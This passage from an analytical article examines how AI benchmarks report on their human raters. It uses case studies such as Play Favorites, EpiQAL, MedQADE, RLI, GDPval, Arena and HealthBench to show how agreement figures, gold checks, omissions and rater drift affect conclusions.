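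Reviewers are often contractors themselves, as in the OpenAI projects where some were responsible for catching colleagues who used AI. They should not compete for tasks with the people they review or earn more for each fault they find.

Reviewers also make errors, which the unnamed ratings mixed in at step 3 help to measure. If a reviewer rejects six of a flagged rater's 20 ratings but also five of 20 from raters in good standing, the review provides almost no evidence against the flagged rater. The organiser can also add ratings that experts have already confirmed as sound or faulty, and have a second reviewer repeat some of the reviews without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

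Successful appeals reveal only some of the wrongful removals, because many removed raters don't appeal. Suppose 20 of 100 removed raters appeal and eight win. An independent reviewer re-examines 20 of the 80 who didn't appeal and finds that three were wrongly removed. At that rate, about 12 of the 80 were wrongly removed, making the total about 20 in 100.

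## Judging a benchmark by what it reports about its raters

An organiser knows which raters it flagged, retrained or removed, but most readers see only the published benchmark. They can still judge the ratings if the organiser reports:

1. who the raters were, how many there were, and the largest share of ratings that one person supplied
2. their accuracy on gold items, and what counted as a correct rating
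3. the share of items with more than one rating, and the agreement on them, with a confidence interval and the mix of verdicts
4. how many raters and ratings it excluded, and the ranking with and without them
5. the dates on which people rated each model
6. a check for drift, such as anchor items
7. the rules on AI use, and how it enforced them.

The survey in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* suggests that a reader will rarely find all seven. Reported figures also need care, because a high figure may result from the mix of answers rather than from good rating.

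### High figures on one-sided data

*Play Favorites*, a study of self-bias in LLM judges, had a trained in-house team score answers from nine models on six qualities, with three raters per answer. The study used attention checks, and a more experienced team rated 210 of the answers as a gold set. The raters' accuracy on this set averaged 91% and was at least 84% on every quality. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time.

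Two other figures in the paper are much lower, with an average correlation of 0.33 between the raters' scores and the experts' and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. The qualities with the highest accuracy tended to have the lowest correlations. Conciseness, for example, had 95% accuracy and a correlation of 0.12, while helpfulness had 84% and 0.56. This is probably because nearly every answer was concise, so a rater who always gave the top mark would have matched the experts without distinguishing between answers. The low correlations don't prove that the raters were poor either, because there were few bad answers to find.

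Noise in the human scores could still affect the study's conclusion. The researchers tested whether LLM judges score their own answers higher than the answers deserve, using the average of three human scores as the measure of quality. Single ratings had an alpha of 0.28, which gives that average a reliability of roughly 0.54 under the Spearman–Brown formula. If a model's answers really were 0.04 points better than its rivals', the human scores would account for only about half of the difference, and an unbiased judge would seem to favour itself by about 0.02, similar to the self-bias the study found. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from other families of models, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

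*EPIQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of multiple-choice epidemiology questions. An LLM wrote the questions and a program scores the models, so the human raters checked only the questions. Three computer science PhD students with biomedical training rated 120 of the 1,432 questions as poor, acceptable or good on several qualities. All three gave the same rating between 47.5% and 68.8% of the time, depending on the subset of questions. They agreed more than 91% of the time on whether a question was at least acceptable.

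The second figure is more relevant to deciding whether to keep a question, but the students rarely chose "poor", so agreement would have been high in any case, and their disagreements are more informative. In the subset that models found hardest, the three students rated 200 combinations of question and quality and disagreed on 105. In 88 of these, they differed only over "acceptable" and "good". In the other 17, at least one student chose "poor", and in 15 of those another chose "good". Serious disputes were therefore uncommon, but when one student rated a question "poor" on some quality, another usually rated it "good" on the same quality. An academic in biostatistics and epidemiology rated 30 of the questions without seeing the students' ratings, and agreed at least 96% of the time with the students' majority view on whether a question was acceptable.

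*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.4% agreement between raters, a figure that also depends on the mix of verdicts. Its benchmark, RLI, gives AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Three raters decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of a professional's. They accepted the best agent's work on only 2.5% of the projects. Two raters who each accepted 2.9% of projects at random would also agree 94.4% of the time.

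The paper has better evidence that the raters were paying attention. When raters compared two agents' work, they chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, compared with the 22% expected from choosing at random among the three possible verdicts. The researchers also audited every pass and rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects, finding no wrongly rejected work. But with so few checks, the true share of wrongful rejections could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score. In that case, the agent's real success rate would be about 8%.

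### Experts who disagree

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers to German medical questions. The benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions, each with answers from five models. All ten physicians rated the same 200 questions. On average, a pair of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.612, and alpha was 0.598. The paper also gives these statistics for each model, with 95% confidence intervals, and kappa ranged from 0.555 to 0.656 across models. The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.208.

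The agreement figures leave out answers that a physician declined to judge for lack of expertise. The typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Going by the author list, eight of the ten physicians work in neurology departments, although the questions come from flashcards for a general medical examination. The physicians also saw a reference answer, which probably raised their agreement.

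Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600 questions, and a tenth physician decided any answer on which they reached no majority. The tenth physician decided 2,537 of the 18,000 answers, or 14%. The paper doesn't report how strict this physician was compared with the others. If the tenth physician accepted 60% of the disputed answers and a typical colleague would have accepted 50%, the measured accuracy would be about 1.4 percentage points too high.

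Patwardhan and colleagues calculate GDPval's agreement rate of 71% by giving half credit when one expert declares a tie and another picks a winner. If a model won 35% of its comparisons, tied 12% and lost 53%, two experts who chose at random at those rates would score 52%. The 71% would then correspond to a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.39. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's.

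Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-grade tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of these second verdicts favoured GPT-5. The paper reports that its blinding was limited because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. But it describes vetting for the professionals who wrote the tasks, not for the additional graders.

### Checks described outside the main page or paper

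Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated on 30 April 2026, explains which models Arena lists and how it pairs them. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and new or leading models may appear more often. Arena reweights the votes to correct for this uneven pairing, but not for who votes. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes and usually more. With exactly 1,000 votes and no ties, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 Elo points, nearly as large as the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

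Arena's policy page doesn't mention filtering votes. Arena describes its filters in a separate changelog, so someone who read only the policy could assume that every vote counts. Arena says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data, but it releases only a fraction of its data. The released data also lacks voter identities, so outsiders can't rerun a filter that depends on a voter's history.

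Raw ratings let readers calculate more for themselves. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the released ratings from WMT's 2026 translation contest. It counts 383 raters and 102,060 items in 23 campaigns, excluding tutorials and attention checks. The busiest rater supplied 3.8% of the ratings, or about 3,900 items. An average campaign has about 4,400 items, so one person could have supplied most of the ratings in a campaign. Readers should therefore look for each rater's share within a campaign. The release also contains 561,481 marked errors, so readers can check whether some raters mark far fewer than others. This is worth doing because Popov and colleagues found sparse marking in the 2024 contest.

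*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. But the original grader is GPT-4.1, as *MeditronFO* (2026) explains, and physicians' ratings are used to test graders. In that test, physicians scored an average F1 of 0.672 against one another, where guessing would give about 0.5. Gemma-4-31B, another possible grader, scored slightly higher against the same physicians, at 0.698. Yet it gave one model a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published result on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard subset. Two graders can therefore agree with physicians to a similar degree and still score the same model differently.

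### The cases side by side

| Benchmark or study | Raters | Accuracy check | Agreement | Question to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Play Favorites* | In-house team, three per answer | 91% on 210 gold items | 81% for all three; alpha 0.28 | How many raters did the researchers remove? |
| EpiQAL | Three PhD students | One expert rated 30 questions | 47.5–68.8% exact; over 91% on acceptability | Are the 1,312 unrated questions sound? |
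| MedQADE | Ten physicians | 88.3% match between each physician and the other nine | 84.1%; kappa 0.612 | How strict was the tenth physician? |
| GDPval | Experts in each occupation, three per answer | No gold accuracy given | 70.8%, with half credit | Did the graders face the same vetting as the task writers? |
| RLI | Trained workers and experts, three per project | Audit of passes; 50 projects rechecked | 94.4% | Does this hold for stronger agents? |
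| Arena | Public voters | Students rechecked 160 comparisons for the 2024 paper | 73–83% with those students | How do the filters affect today's ranking? |
| WMT 2026 | 383 raters | Attention checks | Depends on the overlap in the raw ratings | How much of each campaign did one person rate? |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1, tested against physicians | 29,511 judgements labelled by physicians | F1 of 0.672 between physicians | Did the same grader score both models? |

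### Which omissions could change a conclusion

An omission matters if it could plausibly hide a problem that would change the result. MedQADE has no final verdict on 374 of its 19,000 answers. To test the ranking, a reader can count all the unresolved answers in favour of the lower-ranked model in a pair and against the higher-ranked one. The gap between the top two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, then shrinks from 9.4 points to about 7, so their order doesn't change. But the bottom two, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, are only 1.4 points apart and would narrowly swap places.

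Missing information about exclusions therefore matters most on a leaderboard with close scores, such as Arena's. The number of removed raters matters less in *Play Favorites*, because other people redid their work and the paper reports gold accuracy for the ratings it used.

The missing rules on AI use could matter more in studies that compare LLM judges with people. MedQADE's best LLM evaluator had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, close to the average of 0.709 for a single physician against the other nine. If some physicians had consulted a chatbot, the evaluator would look better than it is. Philipp and colleagues list their own use of AI for writing, searching and coding but state no rule on using it for the ratings. Wei and colleagues state that raters could use an LLM to understand the material but had to score it themselves. Some risk remains because an LLM's explanation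 of a question may repeat the error the rater is supposed to find.

Indirect evidence suggests that copying was not widespread among RLI's raters. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human raters passed 6.25%. If most raters had relied on a similar judge, their pass rate would probably have been much higher.

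Some omissions are minor. A paper that reports kappa doesn't also need to report alpha if the two are as close as they are in MedQADE. Rating dates also hardly matter there, because each physician saw all five models' answers to a question together, so a change in a physician's strictness would affect all the models.

### Scores from different periods

None of these accuracy or agreement figures alone shows that raters kept the same standard over time. *Play Favorites*, MedQADE, GDPval and RLI report no anchor items. The omission matters most for RLI, which compares agents rated months apart.

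RLI's best score had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% by mid-2026, but Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still quoted the original 94.4% agreement. Raters who passed 15.8% of the work at random would agree only 73% of the time, so the old agreement figure looks far more impressive next to the new score than next to the old one. Mazeika and colleagues had predicted that agreement would fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced raters and allowing more time. The Center for AI Safety gives no new agreement figure and doesn't say whether the audit of passes continued.

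Better work can be harder to judge. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A rater had to open the 3D file to notice. In the original study, raters had up to about 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average, which was enough when most of the work had obvious faults.

Scale Labs also states that there is no confidence interval for the pass rate, but a reader can estimate one for each model from the 240 projects. The 95% interval is about 12% to 21% for Fable 5, the leader; 5% to 13% for Opus 4.8; and 4% to 10% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the other two is uncertain. These intervals account for the choice of projects but not for rater errors.

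More lenient rating is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 6 accepted projects to 38, because the raters compare each agent's work with the same professional's work as before. But they still decide how many flaws a client would tolerate, and that standard could have changed. The organisers could check for this by mixing saved work from 2025 into the current batches without labelling it.
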